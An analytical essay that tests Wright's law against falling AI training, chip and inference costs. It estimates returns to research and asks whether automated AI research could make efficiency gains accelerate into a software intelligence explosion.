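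ARK had extended a trend that was already flattening. The record in the DAWNBench contest fell from over $1,000 to $12.60 within a year, then only to $7.43 over the next 18 months. The contest ended in March 2020, which is a partial excuse, because nobody was competing to set a lower record afterwards. The forecast also used only the yearly rate, so its failure is no evidence against Wright's law in particular. (ARK's headline, that training costs improve at 50 times the speed of Moore's law, seems to come from dividing a 100-fold gain over two years by Moore's twofold gain. Measured in doublings, a tenfold yearly gain is 6.6 times as fast.)

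ARK Invest's 2023 forecast may prove more accurate. It put the cost of training a model to GPT-3's level at $4.6 million in 2020 and $450,000 in 2022, and expected that cost to fall 70% a year through 2030. At that rate, it would be about $3,600 in 2026 and $30 in 2030. The trend rests on two data points. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* describes the first as the minimum cost of the cloud computing for GPT-3, and attributes the claim of a tenfold saving by 2022 to the company Mosaic.

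At the price Karpathy paid for compute when he matched GPT-2 in January 2026, the $3,600 in ARK's forecast for 2026 buys about $2 \times 10^{21}$ FLOPs, roughly 1/150 of what OpenAI used for GPT-3. The forecast therefore requires training to have become 150 times more efficient in six years, or 2.3-fold a year. Most published estimates are at least that high, so the forecast is plausible, though confirming it would take a training run. The cost of matching GPT-2 has fallen more slowly than ARK's rate, by 2.5-fold (60%) a year according to a calculation by Karpathy that Willison quotes. If the cost of matching GPT-3 followed that trend from 2022, it would be about $300 in 2030 instead of $30.

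ARK's forecast for chips is the one that uses Wright's law. *Applying Wright's Law To AI Accelerators* (Downing, 2022) compared five Nvidia chips, from the K80 of 2014 to the H100 of 2022. The cost of buying and running enough hardware to match one K80 fell from $11,408 to $59. Downing estimated the total performance Nvidia had sold, in K80 equivalents, and found that this cost fell 37.5% each time the total doubled. He forecast a cost of 5 cents in 2030.

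If the cost kept falling 48% a year, as in Downing's table, it would be about 31 cents in 2030. Moore's law and Wright's law give different forecasts here because Downing expected production to speed up. Reaching 5 cents would take about 15 doublings in eight years, while his figures imply 11 in the previous eight.

The evidence since then points to a much higher cost. At the 49% yearly growth in performance per dollar that Epoch AI reports, the cost would fall only to about $2.40 by 2030, nearly 50 times the forecast. The measures differ, since Epoch AI doesn't count the extra operations a chip can do with shorter numbers, while part of the H100's advantage in Downing's table comes from using 8 bits instead of 32. But moving from 8 bits to 4 would add only a factor of two. A more likely reason for the gap is the H100, which Downing rated at 15 times the performance of the chip before it.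 Without the H100, the yearly fall in his table is 38% instead of 48%.

ARK's figures for inference are also at the high end. In ARK Invest's *AI Infrastructure*, Downing says that the cost of reaching a fixed score on Artificial Analysis's index fell 99% in a year. That is a hundredfold fall, while Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues found 5- to 12-fold falls for best-value models. Falls as large as ARK's occur for some scores over some periods, so its figure may be accurate but not typical.

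### What would count as experience?

**The number of chips made** is the closest equivalent to Wright's count of aircraft built, and the data are fairly good. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that the amount of AI computing capacity added worldwide doubles every nine months. Combined with the 49% yearly growth in performance per dollar, this gives a learning rate of about 26% for AI chips, well below ARK's 37.5%. The figure is rough because the two series don't cover exactly the same period.

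One still has to decide whether to count chips or their computing power. Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPU chips, shipped about 65% more of them in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second, but their total computing power doubled because the newer chips were faster.

Counting computation, as ARK does, can produce an experience curve even if nobody learns anything from production. Suppose the price of a unit of computation falls at rate $m$ and total spending grows at rate $s$. Buyers then get $s + m$ more units each year (in continuous growth rates), and cumulative output eventually grows at the same rate. The exponent in Wright's law is therefore

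$$b = -\frac{m}{s + m}$$

If spending is constant, $b = -1$ and the learning rate is exactly 50%, no matter how fast the price falls. A faster chip both lowers the price and raises the measured experience. ARK's 37.5% curve for chips requires only that spending grew by about 37% a year while prices fell, for whatever reason.

Under the formula, a learning rate above 50%, such as Wood's 54%, also means that spending is shrinking if growth is steady. But spending on AI has grown enormously, so ARK must be measuring cost and experience in different units, perhaps by counting better software in the cost but not in the experience.

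**Tokens served** are what customers pay for, but the public data come mainly from OpenRouter, the marketplace that Zhang, Zhang and Xu studied, and from occasional company totals. It is unclear what a developer learns by serving another trillion tokens. Serving many customers at once lowers the cost of each token, but this saving is an economy of scale and would disappear if the customers left. Heavy use may help indirectly by providing data and revenue for training the next model.

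**Training computation** is closer to the work of discovering better methods. Epoch AI (2026) estimates that the computation used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. This measure gives one huge run as much weight as a thousand runs a thousandth of its size, although developers may well learn more from the small ones. Outsiders also rarely know how much computation companies use for experiments that never become products.

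**Models trained** are the easiest to count, but the count depends on who does the counting. Epoch AI's database listed 796 notable models from the whole history of machine learning when *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024) used it. Zhang and colleagues collected data on 785 versions from 64 developers in just two and a half years. Either way, the number probably grows too slowly to explain the fall in prices. Quality-adjusted prices fell about 27-fold over the 32 months that Zhang and colleagues studied. If the number of models doubled in that time, the learning rate would have to be 96%, and if it quadrupled, 81%. (Research effort is another candidate, and the most natural one if ideas are what lower costs.)

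### Fitting the law to token prices

Tokens have the most detailed price data, so they make the best worked example. OpenRouter's volume rose from 12 billion tokens a week in February 2024 to 164 trillion in October 2026, while quality-adjusted prices fell 71% a year. In continuous rates, volume grew at

$$r = \frac{\ln(164{,}000/12)}{2.67} \approx 3.57$$

per year, or about 35-fold, and prices fell at $m = -\ln 0.29 \approx 1.24$. When volume grows steadily, cumulative volume grows at the same rate, so

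$$b = -\frac{m}{r} \approx -0.35 \qquad LR = 1 - 2^{-0.35} \approx 21\%$$

This is almost exactly Wright's figure for aircraft, but the match is a coincidence. The industry's output may have grown more slowly than OpenRouter's. If it grew tenfold a year, the same prices imply a learning rate of 31%.

The next table repeats the calculation for other measures of experience. The last column uses a different price series, from Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, who found that prices for the best-value models on science questions fell 5.3-fold a year.

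| Experience | Growth per year | Learning rate, prices falling 3.4-fold a year | Learning rate, prices falling 5.3-fold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens on OpenRouter | 35-fold | 21% | 28% |
| Tokens, if output grew more slowly | 10-fold | 31% | 39% |
| Frontier training computation | 5-fold | 41% | 51% |
| AI computing capacity | 2.5-fold | 60% | 71% |

A learning rate for AI therefore means little without a stated measure of experience, and using it for forecasting also requires a forecast of that measure.

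Moore's law fits these numbers just as well. Under Moore's law, the price follows $e^{-1.24t}$, with $t$ in years, and falls to 3.7% of its starting level after 32 months. Under Wright's law, the price falls 21% each time volume doubles, and 13.7 doublings also reduce it to 3.7%. If volume keeps growing 35-fold a year, both laws predict that prices will fall another 71% in the next year, as Sahal's result implies.

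The calculation doesn't even test whether the curve is a power law, because two average growth rates determine a slope but not the curve's shape. McNerney and colleagues use "experience curve" for any plot of cost against cumulative production and "Wright's law" for the hypothesis that the plot follows a power law. A test of that hypothesis would use weekly prices and volumes, and would have to account for the date as well as cumulative volume, since the two rise together.

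Lower prices probably also increase output. Altman writes that they lead to much more use, and Wood and Downing argue that falling costs create demand. If they are right, cheaper AI caused part of the growth in tokens, and Nordhaus's argument applies. Some or all of the 21% could then appear even if nobody learned anything from serving tokens.

### Existing models hardly get cheaper

Wright studied a factory that built the same aircraft repeatedly and needed fewer hours for each one. The most serious objection to using Wright's law for AI is that language models don't follow this pattern, because nearly all of the fall in their quality-adjusted prices comes from new models.

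For example, Zhang and colleagues report that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet took more than 80% of paid revenue on OpenRouter in early 2025. Its cumulative output must have doubled many times, yet its list price never changed. After Anthropic released a successor, the model lost three quarters of its share within four weeks. None of the four leading models whose histories Zhang and colleagues traced had more than five price changes, and two had at most one. When the price of a heavily used model did change, it was as likely to rise as to fall.

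Few models stay popular long enough for much learning by doing to happen. A typical frontier model loses half its share of revenue within twelve weeks, and developers stop serving models after a median of sixteen months.

These are prices, whereas Wright measured hours of labour. A developer may get better at serving a model and keep the saving as profit. OpenAI estimates that better code reduced the cost of serving GPT-5.6 Luna by 20%, which suggests that some learning of this kind takes place. This saving is small compared with the fall in quality-adjusted prices, and rewriting code is arguably research rather than production experience.

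A defender of Wright's law can reply that the product is a level of capability, and that each model is only a way of making it. On this view, GPT-4's price in 2023 and the price of a much smaller model with the same abilities in 2025 are two points on one curve. Researchers treat computer memory the same way when they fit Wright's law to its cost across many generations of chips, although the amount of memory on each chip is fixed.

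Whether the price falls depends on what counts as the product. The price of a particular model is roughly flat, and Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the best available model rises 3- to 18-fold a year. Only the price of a fixed capability falls, as Wright's law requires. Treating a fixed capability as the product seems reasonable for someone who wants a task done and doesn't care which model does it.

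The reply makes Wright's law usable as a description but weakens the explanation behind it. For experience to lower the cost of a capability, lessons from one model have to carry over to the next, which often comes from a different company. Rivals' newer models take about four fifths of the share that a frontier model loses. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released models at about a tenth of its competitors' prices, although it had presumably served far fewer tokens than OpenAI had. A company's own production experience can't explain those prices. Experience shared across the industry through published papers and copied techniques could explain them, but so could DeepSeek's research.

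Zhang and colleagues find that developers carry valuable capability from one model to the next. A model version loses about 96% of its value in a year, measured by its share of revenue, while the capability that a developer carries forward loses only about 40% to 50%. This supports the idea of lasting know-how, but it doesn't show whether that know-how comes from making and serving models or from research that would have happened anyway.

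### Scaling laws are a different kind of curve

Neural scaling laws are power laws, like Wright's law, so people easily confuse the two. In the most thorough comparison, *Learning Curves in Natural and Artificial Systems*, Dmitry Novikov (2026) writes that an engineer planning a large training run is "using Wright's curve, with tokens in place of aircraft".

Novikov's model has a learner who meets one situation after another, where situation $k$ comes up with probability $p_k$. In the simplest version the learner masters a situation on first meeting it and never forgets. After $D$ encounters, the chance that the next situation is a new one is

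$$x(D) = \sum_k p_k (1 - p_k)^D$$

Each term is the chance that situation $k$ comes next, multiplied by the chance that it has not come up before. How quickly $x$ falls depends on how common the different situations are.

Suppose there are 100 equally common situations. Then $x(D) = 0.99^D$, which is 37% after 100 encounters, 13% after 200 and 1.8% after 400. Each additional 100 encounters removes the same proportion of the remaining error, so the curve is exponential.

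Now suppose that a few situations are common and a great many are rare, with $p_k$ proportional to $k^{-(1+\beta)}$. The learner quickly masters the common ones and then has to wait longer and longer for each new one. The result is a power law:

$$x(D) \propto D^{-\beta/(1+\beta)}$$

With $\beta = 0.5$ the exponent is −1/3, and each doubling of encounters reduces the error by 21%. The learner is the same in both cases, so the environment determines the shape of the curve.

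Other mechanisms give the same shape. If a group of learners each improve exponentially but at different speeds, the fast ones soon have little error left, and the slow ones account for most of the average. For one natural distribution of speeds, the average error after $t$ steps is $1/(1+t)$. Muth's model of a manufacturer searching at random for cheaper methods gives the same formula for cost. Novikov's third mechanism works within a single learner, whose error consists of many components that shrink at different rates. He concludes that nobody can tell from a learning curve alone which mechanism produced it.

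That conclusion matters for AI prices because even if they followed a perfect power law in cumulative tokens, the curve wouldn't show that serving tokens caused the fall. Novikov also argues that calling a curve exponential or a power law means nothing until one names the variable on the horizontal axis. If cumulative tokens grow at a constant percentage rate, prices that fall exponentially over time also follow a power law in tokens.

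His model is a simplification, as he acknowledges. It treats each situation as either mastered or not, so learning about one never helps with a similar one. Neural networks are useful largely because they can apply what they learn to similar situations. The model is better at explaining why power laws are so common than at explaining any particular network.

Although the curves have the same shape, a scaling law describes how error falls as a developer spends more on a training run using a fixed method, while Wright's law describes how the cost of a fixed result falls as an industry gains experience. Novikov uses exponents of about 0.34 for both parameters and data, so the reducible error falls as the 0.17th power of computation when a developer divides the budget well between the two. Doubling the computation reduces this error by 11%, and halving the error takes about 59 times as much computation.

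Under a fixed scaling law, AI would get cheaper only through better hardware, because repeating a training run with the same method and data takes the same number of FLOPs every time. The token count in a scaling law restarts at zero whenever someone trains a model from scratch, whereas experience in Wright's law keeps accumulating. Efficiency improves when a new method or better data shifts the scaling curve, and the curve doesn't show how often that will happen.

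### What observations would separate the laws?

A sharp break in output growth would be the most informative event, and it would settle the matter much faster in AI than in most industries. At its average growth rate, OpenRouter has served half of all its tokens in the last ten weeks. If weekly volume stopped growing, cumulative volume would soon fall far below its old trend. The table shows prices after such a break as a share of the price when growth stopped, using the 21% learning rate.

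| Time after growth stops | Moore's law | Wright's law |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 73% | 80% |
| 6 months | 54% | 70% |
| 1 year | 29% | 59% |
| 2 years | 8% | 48% |

The forecasts differ by a factor of two after one year. In an industry that has the same learning rate and doubles its cumulative output every two years, they would differ by only about 6% after two years.

Smaller changes in production would also be informative. By the formula of Lafond and colleagues, about 97% of the variation in annual production would show up in cumulative production if an industry grew 35-fold a year, compared with 22% if it grew 10% a year. However, AI has only a few years of good price data.

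The cause of the break would matter as much as its size. If customers stopped buying because models had stopped improving, slower progress would have caused the slower growth in output, not the reverse. An outside limit on output, such as an electricity shortage or a new law, would be a better test. Researchers would then need cost figures rather than prices, since a shortage lets sellers raise prices even while their costs fall. They would also have to check that developers kept up their research, to tell whether lost production or lost research had slowed the decline in costs.

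Training computation began growing much faster around 2010. According to *The Cost of AI Training is Improving*, the computation used in AI doubled every two years from 1960 to 2010 and then grew tenfold a year. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* gives a slower later rate for the largest models, a doubling about every six months. If training computation were the experience that matters in Wright's law, efficiency should have started improving several times faster after 2010. Nobody can check this, because the main measurements of efficiency start with AlexNet in 2012.

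Ho and colleagues' language-model data allow a weaker test, because growth in training computation seems to have sped up again during the period the data cover. The researchers found no strong evidence that methods improved faster after any particular year. This slightly favours Moore's law, but their estimates are so uncertain that the researchers could easily have missed a moderate acceleration.

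Any version of Wright's law that fits AI has to count experience across much of the field, because work on other models and data has made old models cheaper to match. Hardly anyone has had a commercial reason to train a model as weak as GPT-2 for years, yet the cost of doing so has kept falling. It dropped by a quarter within weeks in early 2026, when nanochat's contributors switched to a better dataset. If experience meant the number of GPT-2-level models made, Wright's law would have predicted far less progress.

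## Do gains keep coming as research effort accumulates?

New methods come from research, so cumulative research effort is a more natural measure of experience for AI than chips made or tokens served. Published estimates suggest that each doubling of this effort has reduced the computation needed for a fixed result by roughly 45% to 75%. Returns that high would be enough, or nearly enough, for automated research to keep speeding itself up. But the estimates include some progress that probably came from larger training runs rather than research.

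### Returns to research as a Wright exponent

Let $A$ be algorithmic efficiency and $R$ the research effort so far, measured in years of researchers' work. If

$$A \propto R^{\,r}$$

then doubling $R$ multiplies efficiency by $2^r$. The exponent $r$ is the returns to research. The computation needed for a fixed result is proportional to $1/A$, so it falls as $R^{-r}$. This is Wright's law with $b = -r$, and the learning rate is $1 - 2^{-r}$. (Sahal's derivation used the same letter for the growth rate of production, which is a different quantity.)

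When $r = 1$, each doubling of research halves the computation needed. Wright's 20% learning rate corresponds to $r \approx 0.32$, and a 75% learning rate corresponds to $r = 2$. In the simplest version of Muth's model of random search for cheaper methods, $r$ is exactly 1.

Economists usually get to $r$ through an equation that Charles Jones introduced in 1995 to describe productivity. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, write it as

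$$\frac{1}{A}\frac{dA}{dt} = \theta A^{-\beta} I^{\lambda}$$

Here $I$ is the research effort at a given moment and $\theta$ is a constant. The exponent $\beta$ measures how much harder further gains become as efficiency $A$ rises. The exponent $\lambda$ is below 1 if people working at the same time duplicate one another's work. The returns to research are $r = \lambda/\beta$. If nobody duplicates work, $\lambda = 1$ and $A^\beta$ grows linearly with cumulative research $R$, so $A \propto R^{1/\beta}$ once the starting value no longer matters.

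Now suppose efficiency grows at a steady rate $g_A$ and research at a steady rate $g_I$. The left side of the equation is then constant, so the right side must be too, which requires $\beta g_A = \lambda g_I$. Therefore

$$r = \frac{\lambda}{\beta} = \frac{g_A}{g_I}$$

This is Sahal's argument with research in place of production, and it has the same weakness, because dividing one steady growth rate by another gives a ratio whether or not research caused the gains.

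### A worked example

Tadepalli estimates that staff at the leading AI companies has grown about 2.4-fold a year since late 2022, a continuous rate of 0.86. If efficiency grows 3-fold a year, then

$$r = \frac{\ln 3}{0.86} = \frac{1.10}{0.86} \approx 1.3$$

If efficiency improves 10-fold a year, $r$ is about 2.7. Changing the yearly factor from 3-fold to 10-fold only about doubles estimates of $r$, because $r$ depends on the logarithm of that factor. In his February 2026 essay for Epoch AI, Anson Ho expected the change to raise them "several-fold".

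The choice of what counts as research effort matters more. Tadepalli also gives the growth in research and engineering staff across the whole sector, and a combined measure that gives two-thirds of the weight to the computation companies spend on experiments:

| Measure of research effort | Growth per year | $r$ if efficiency grows 3-fold a year | $r$ if it grows 10-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff across the sector | 1.23-fold | 5.3 | 11 |
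| Staff at leading AI companies | 2.4-fold | 1.3 | 2.7 |
| Company staff and experiments combined | 3.2-fold | 0.96 | 2.0 |

It isn't obvious which row is right. Erdil and colleagues discuss the same problem for chess programs, where one could count only the people who work on the best programs or everyone who works on game-playing software. The narrow count usually grows faster in a new field because it starts from a smaller base, so it gives a lower $r$. For AI, a narrow count leaves out published academic work that companies use, while a broad one includes many people whose work doesn't make training more efficient.

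Dividing growth rates can also mislead when research effort hasn't grown steadily, especially if $\lambda$ is small. Erdil and colleagues therefore prefer to fit the equation to detailed data when available. But they report that often no measure of research effort predicts progress significantly better than assuming effort has no effect ($\lambda = 0$). In those cases the data can't separate the effect of research from that of time, just as they usually can't for production.

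### Published estimates of r

Most estimates for AI come from a few closely connected researchers. In *The Software Intelligence Explosion Debate Needs Experiments*, Ho and Whitfill (2025) estimated $r$ for image recognition, reinforcement learning and language models. Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden, at the research organisation Forethought, separately estimated $r$ for image recognition. In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Davidson compared efficiency trends in several fields with the growth of research. The table gives the figures Tadepalli collected and the learning rates they imply.

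| Source | Field | $r$ | Range | Learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 | 44% |
| Davidson and Houlden | Image recognition | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 | 56% |
| Ho and Whitfill | Image recognition | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 | 58% |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 | 73% |
| Eth and Davidson | Several fields | not given | 1 to 4 | 50% to 94% |
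| Tadepalli | Mainly the use of language models | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 | 52% |

The chess estimate has the best data, because Stockfish, an open-source chess program, has a detailed record of improvements from 2013 to 2024. But Stockfish's efficiency jumped in 2020, when the developers added a neural network, and a steady trend fits that jump poorly. Ho and Whitfill describe their estimates as very uncertain and their measures of research and progress as very imperfect.

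The central estimates are all well above Wright's 0.32. Most of the ranges extend both above and below 1, the value that matters most.

### Why steady progress has needed more researchers

Even with a high $r$, exponential progress requires a growing number of researchers. Suppose $r = 1$ and 100 researchers have worked for ten years, or 1,000 researcher-years in total. The next halving of computation takes another 1,000 researcher-years, which is ten years if the staff stays at 100. The halving after that takes 20 years. To keep halvings equally far apart, the staff would have to double with each one.

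Moore's law has needed this kind of growth. Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb, in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), found that doubling the number of transistors on a chip took more than 18 times as many researchers in the 2010s as in the early 1970s. An 18-fold increase over about 43 years is growth of roughly 7% a year. With a doubling of transistors every two years, that gives

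$$r \approx \frac{0.35}{0.067} \approx 5$$

Chip research has had far better returns than the central estimates suggest for AI research, but the industry still had to keep hiring more researchers to maintain the regular pace of Moore's law.

Bloom and colleagues counted researchers by dividing research spending by wages. This may overstate the growth in effort if an industry's later hires are less productive than its first ones, and the true $r$ would then be even higher. They also left out many technologies because they could not work out which research to count. The price of light, for example, fell because of research on generators, fluorescent bulbs and LEDs.

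Lu (2026), in *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings*, argues that AI depends on repeated gains in the same way. Because scaling laws have diminishing returns, a developer with a fixed energy budget needs continual improvements in chips, number formats, algorithms and software to keep making progress. Lu assumes that the reducible error is inversely proportional to computation raised to the power 0.063. By Lu's formula, ten years on a constant budget would reduce this error by 14% with no efficiency gains, by 25% if efficiency doubled every two years, and by 50% if it tripled every year. The benefit depends on the exponent, and at the 0.17 that Novikov's figures imply, doubling efficiency every two years would reduce the error by 53%.

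Lu treats Moore's law as an expectation that the chip industry organised itself around, and thinks AI developers now work in a similar way. That seems to describe their incentive correctly, but needing efficiency to double doesn't guarantee that it will, and each doubling takes more research than the one before.

Human staff can't keep supplying that research at the recent rate for long. A company with 1,000 employees that grew 2.4-fold a year would have over five million after ten years. Progress in efficiency will have to slow unless returns improve or something other than people does the research.

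### What changes if AI does the research

If AI systems did all of the research, a company could add researchers without hiring anyone. Doubling the efficiency of a model would let the same chips run twice as many copies of it. By the definition of $r$, each doubling of efficiency takes $2^{1/r}$ times as much research as the last, but twice as many AI researchers would now be doing it. Each doubling therefore takes

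$$2^{1/r - 1}$$

times as long as the last, assuming that AI researchers don't duplicate one another's work. The time per doubling shrinks if $r$ is above 1 and grows if it is below 1. If the first doubling takes 12 months, the next three go as follows:

| $r$ | Second doubling | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 24 months | 48 months | 96 months |
| 0.83 (chess) | 14 months | 16 months | 18 months |
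| 1.07 (Tadepalli) | 11.5 months | 11 months | 10.5 months |
| 1.89 (language models) | 8.7 months | 6.2 months | 4.5 months |

In the last row, the doubling times shrink so quickly that efficiency would become infinite after about 43 months. The equation must stop holding before then, but a company could see many doublings first.

People who study this possibility call it a software intelligence explosion, meaning that progress keeps accelerating without more chips or human researchers. Chip research has a much higher $r$ but has had no such explosion, because until recently better chips did little of the research on chips. Automating the research isn't sufficient either. If $r$ is 0.83, progress would suddenly speed up with full automation and then gradually slow down. That outcome would conflict with the mathematician I. J. Good's 1965 claim that machines able to design better machines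 would "unquestionably" lead to an intelligence explosion.

Eth and Davidson expect that sudden increase to be large, because companies could soon run orders of magnitude more automated researchers than there are leading human ones. They estimate that the efficiency of language models doubles about every six months, and conclude that software has probably improved faster than research effort has grown. They think this favours acceleration, but that limited computation for experiments and the months needed to train each new model are obstacles. More efficient methods could ease both, since experiments and training would need less computation.

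### How strong is the feedback now?

The simple calculation assumes that efficiency gains only produce more copies of an equally good researcher. They can also produce a more capable one. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, from September 2026, takes account of this by multiplying three quantities:

- the returns to research, $r$
- the proportional increase in research effort from one more point of AI capability
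- the points of capability gained for each unit increase in the logarithm of efficiency.

Progress accelerates by itself if the product is above 1. The paper measures capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which builds on the scale in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. The paper assumes that efficiency and research effort both grew 3-fold a year, so $r = 1$, and estimates the third quantity at 6.5. The second quantity must therefore exceed $1/6.5$, which means each additional point on the index must lead to about 15% more research.

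If efficiency triples, capability rises by about seven points. If each point adds about 15% to research effort, effort also triples, which is just enough to keep the same rate of progress when $r = 1$.

The best available evidence suggests a smaller effect. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in early 2025, studies had found no clear benefit from AI for engineers' productivity. Anthropic's staff later reported a fourfold increase. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so a fourfold increase works out to about 9% per point, compounded. The paper considers the fourfold figure very likely too high, and a METR survey found self-reported gains of only 1.4- to 2-fold.

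The conclusion that feedback is still too weak depends on the assumed rate of efficiency growth. If efficiency had grown 10-fold a year while research effort grew 3-fold, $r$ would be 2.1 and the threshold would fall to about 7% per point. The 9% figure would then exceed the threshold, but the figure for a twofold gain in productivity, about 4% per point, would still be below it. The effect per point is probably rising, as the paper notes, because models have only recently become useful for much of the work.

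AI may also speed up only some parts of the work. If half of the computation in training goes to a process that AI can't improve, even unlimited progress on the other half only doubles efficiency. Progress would speed up for a while, then stall once that process takes up most of the remaining computation.

### Efficiency and capability as separate limits

Tadepalli objects to treating research effort as a single quantity, because this implies that enough first-year students could replace one outstanding researcher. His model divides research into many tasks, all of them necessary. Capability is the share of these tasks that AI can do, and efficiency is how much work it does per unit of computation on the tasks it can do.

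An explosion requires both efficiency and capability to improve quickly. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people limit progress. If only capability improves, the same computation is spread over more tasks, so the total supply of AI labour doesn't grow.

Each limit has its own version of $r$, and both must exceed 1. For efficiency, Tadepalli divides a growth rate of 0.92 by the 0.86 growth rate for company staff and gets 1.07. For capability, he starts from METR's measurements of the length of tasks AI can complete half the time, where length is the time a skilled person needs. This length has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. He estimates that each doubling lets AI take over about 60% of the research work that only people could do before. After removing the part of the trend that came from more training computation, he gets an $r$ of 3.45.

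Capability therefore looks more than sufficient and efficiency barely sufficient. When Tadepalli varied all the inputs over plausible ranges, both values exceeded 1 in 49% of the simulations, and efficiency was the lower of the two in 80%. He says that 49% is not the probability of an explosion. Uncertainty about the rate of efficiency growth accounted for 45% of the variation in the outcome.

The 60% capability figure is uncertain because it comes from the distribution of only 15 tasks longer than four hours. The model also counts only the computation that runs AI researchers, not the computation for experiments and for training new models, where critics expect the feedback to fail.

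### The computation bottleneck

A large share of the measured efficiency gains may come from a few methods that save more in larger training runs. If so, some of the progress attributed to research in estimates of $r$ came from companies buying more chips. Anson Ho argues in his essay that existing estimates of $r$ are too high for this reason. If he is right, researchers with a fixed amount of computation would make slower progress than one would expect from the historical record.

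Using figures from the first version of Gundlach and colleagues' paper, Forethought's notes on scale-dependent algorithms calculate that efficiency doubled about every 7 months between 2017 and 2025 when measured at the growing scale of real training runs, but only every 13 months at a fixed $10^{18}$ FLOPs. If research effort grew at Tadepalli's rate, the first figure gives an $r$ of about 1.4 and the second about 0.7. Staff probably grew more slowly before late 2022, which would raise both values, but the correction for scale is large enough to change the answer about acceleration.

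Nearly all progress at fixed scale still comes from the switch from LSTMs to Transformers. If we count only the changes that Gundlach and colleagues found to help equally at any scale, efficiency grew 2.6-fold in eleven years and $r$ is about 0.1. That estimate is surely too low, because it excludes the Transformer, which researchers had to invent before anyone could scale it up.

An appendix to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* compares two extreme cases. In the usual model, capability $C$ depends on the product of efficiency $A$ and training computation $T$, so better methods always help. In the alternative,

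$$C = \min(A, T) \times T$$

If $T = 100$, raising $A$ from 10 to 100 increases $C$ from 1,000 to 10,000, but raising $A$ further to 1,000 adds nothing until $T$ also grows. Automated researchers could then discover excellent methods that nobody has enough computation to use.

The same appendix offers a reply. Researchers may have found methods that work best at large scale because they expected to train larger models every year. If computation stopped growing, they would have reason to look for methods that make better use of small runs, as many university groups already do. No one knows how many such methods exist. Ho doubts they are easy to find, because people would probably have found easy ones already, but he thinks better training data might bring gains without larger runs. He considers an explosion less likely than he did before, though still possible.

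Forethought's notes also point out that scale dependence could make an explosion more likely. Each increase in computation may make previously useless methods worthwhile, so past progress at fixed scale could be a poor guide to what researchers would find at $10^{32}$ FLOPs. Larger runs also make good methods easier to recognise. Even a badly written Transformer would now clearly beat an LSTM. For these reasons, the notes suggest that limiting the size of training runs would slow progress more than people have assumed, while restricting research would achieve less if training runs kept growing.

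The computation available for experiments also limits progress, because researchers need to test their ideas, and some that work in small models fail in large ones. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure whether additional researchers can make up for a lack of computation. When they counted all research computation, the two were good substitutes, with an elasticity of 2.58. When they counted experiments at the scale of the largest models, the elasticity was about zero, meaning that extra researchers would achieve nothing without extra computation. Their data aren't sufficient to determine which estimate is closer to the truth.

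### Measuring effort when AI does part of the work

Headcount is a poor measure of research effort because company totals include salespeople and lawyers, and it is getting worse as AI agents do more of the work. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months. At Anthropic, lines of code merged per engineer per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. Lines of code are a crude measure, but research effort has almost certainly grown faster than staff.

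Ignoring AI's contribution to research effort makes the estimate of $r$ too high. Suppose staff grows 2.4-fold in a year and AI doubles what each person gets done, so effort grows 4.8-fold. If efficiency triples over the same year, $r$ is 0.7 instead of the 1.3 that headcount alone gives.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* proposes averaging the growth of staff, experimental computation and the computation that runs AI researchers, weighted by how much companies spend on each. Companies don't publish those spending figures. Total research spending could be used instead, but it would need adjusting for price changes, and computation keeps getting cheaper while salaries don't.

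Experiments can measure the returns more directly. In July 2026 METR compared AI agents with human contributors at speeding up the training of NanoGPT. METR estimated from interviews that human work cost about $2,500 for each 1% of speed-up. The agents' first improvements cost less, but their progress nearly stopped after a few thousand dollars per run. This was a single run on a small program that people had already optimised heavily, so agents may do better where more easy improvements remain.
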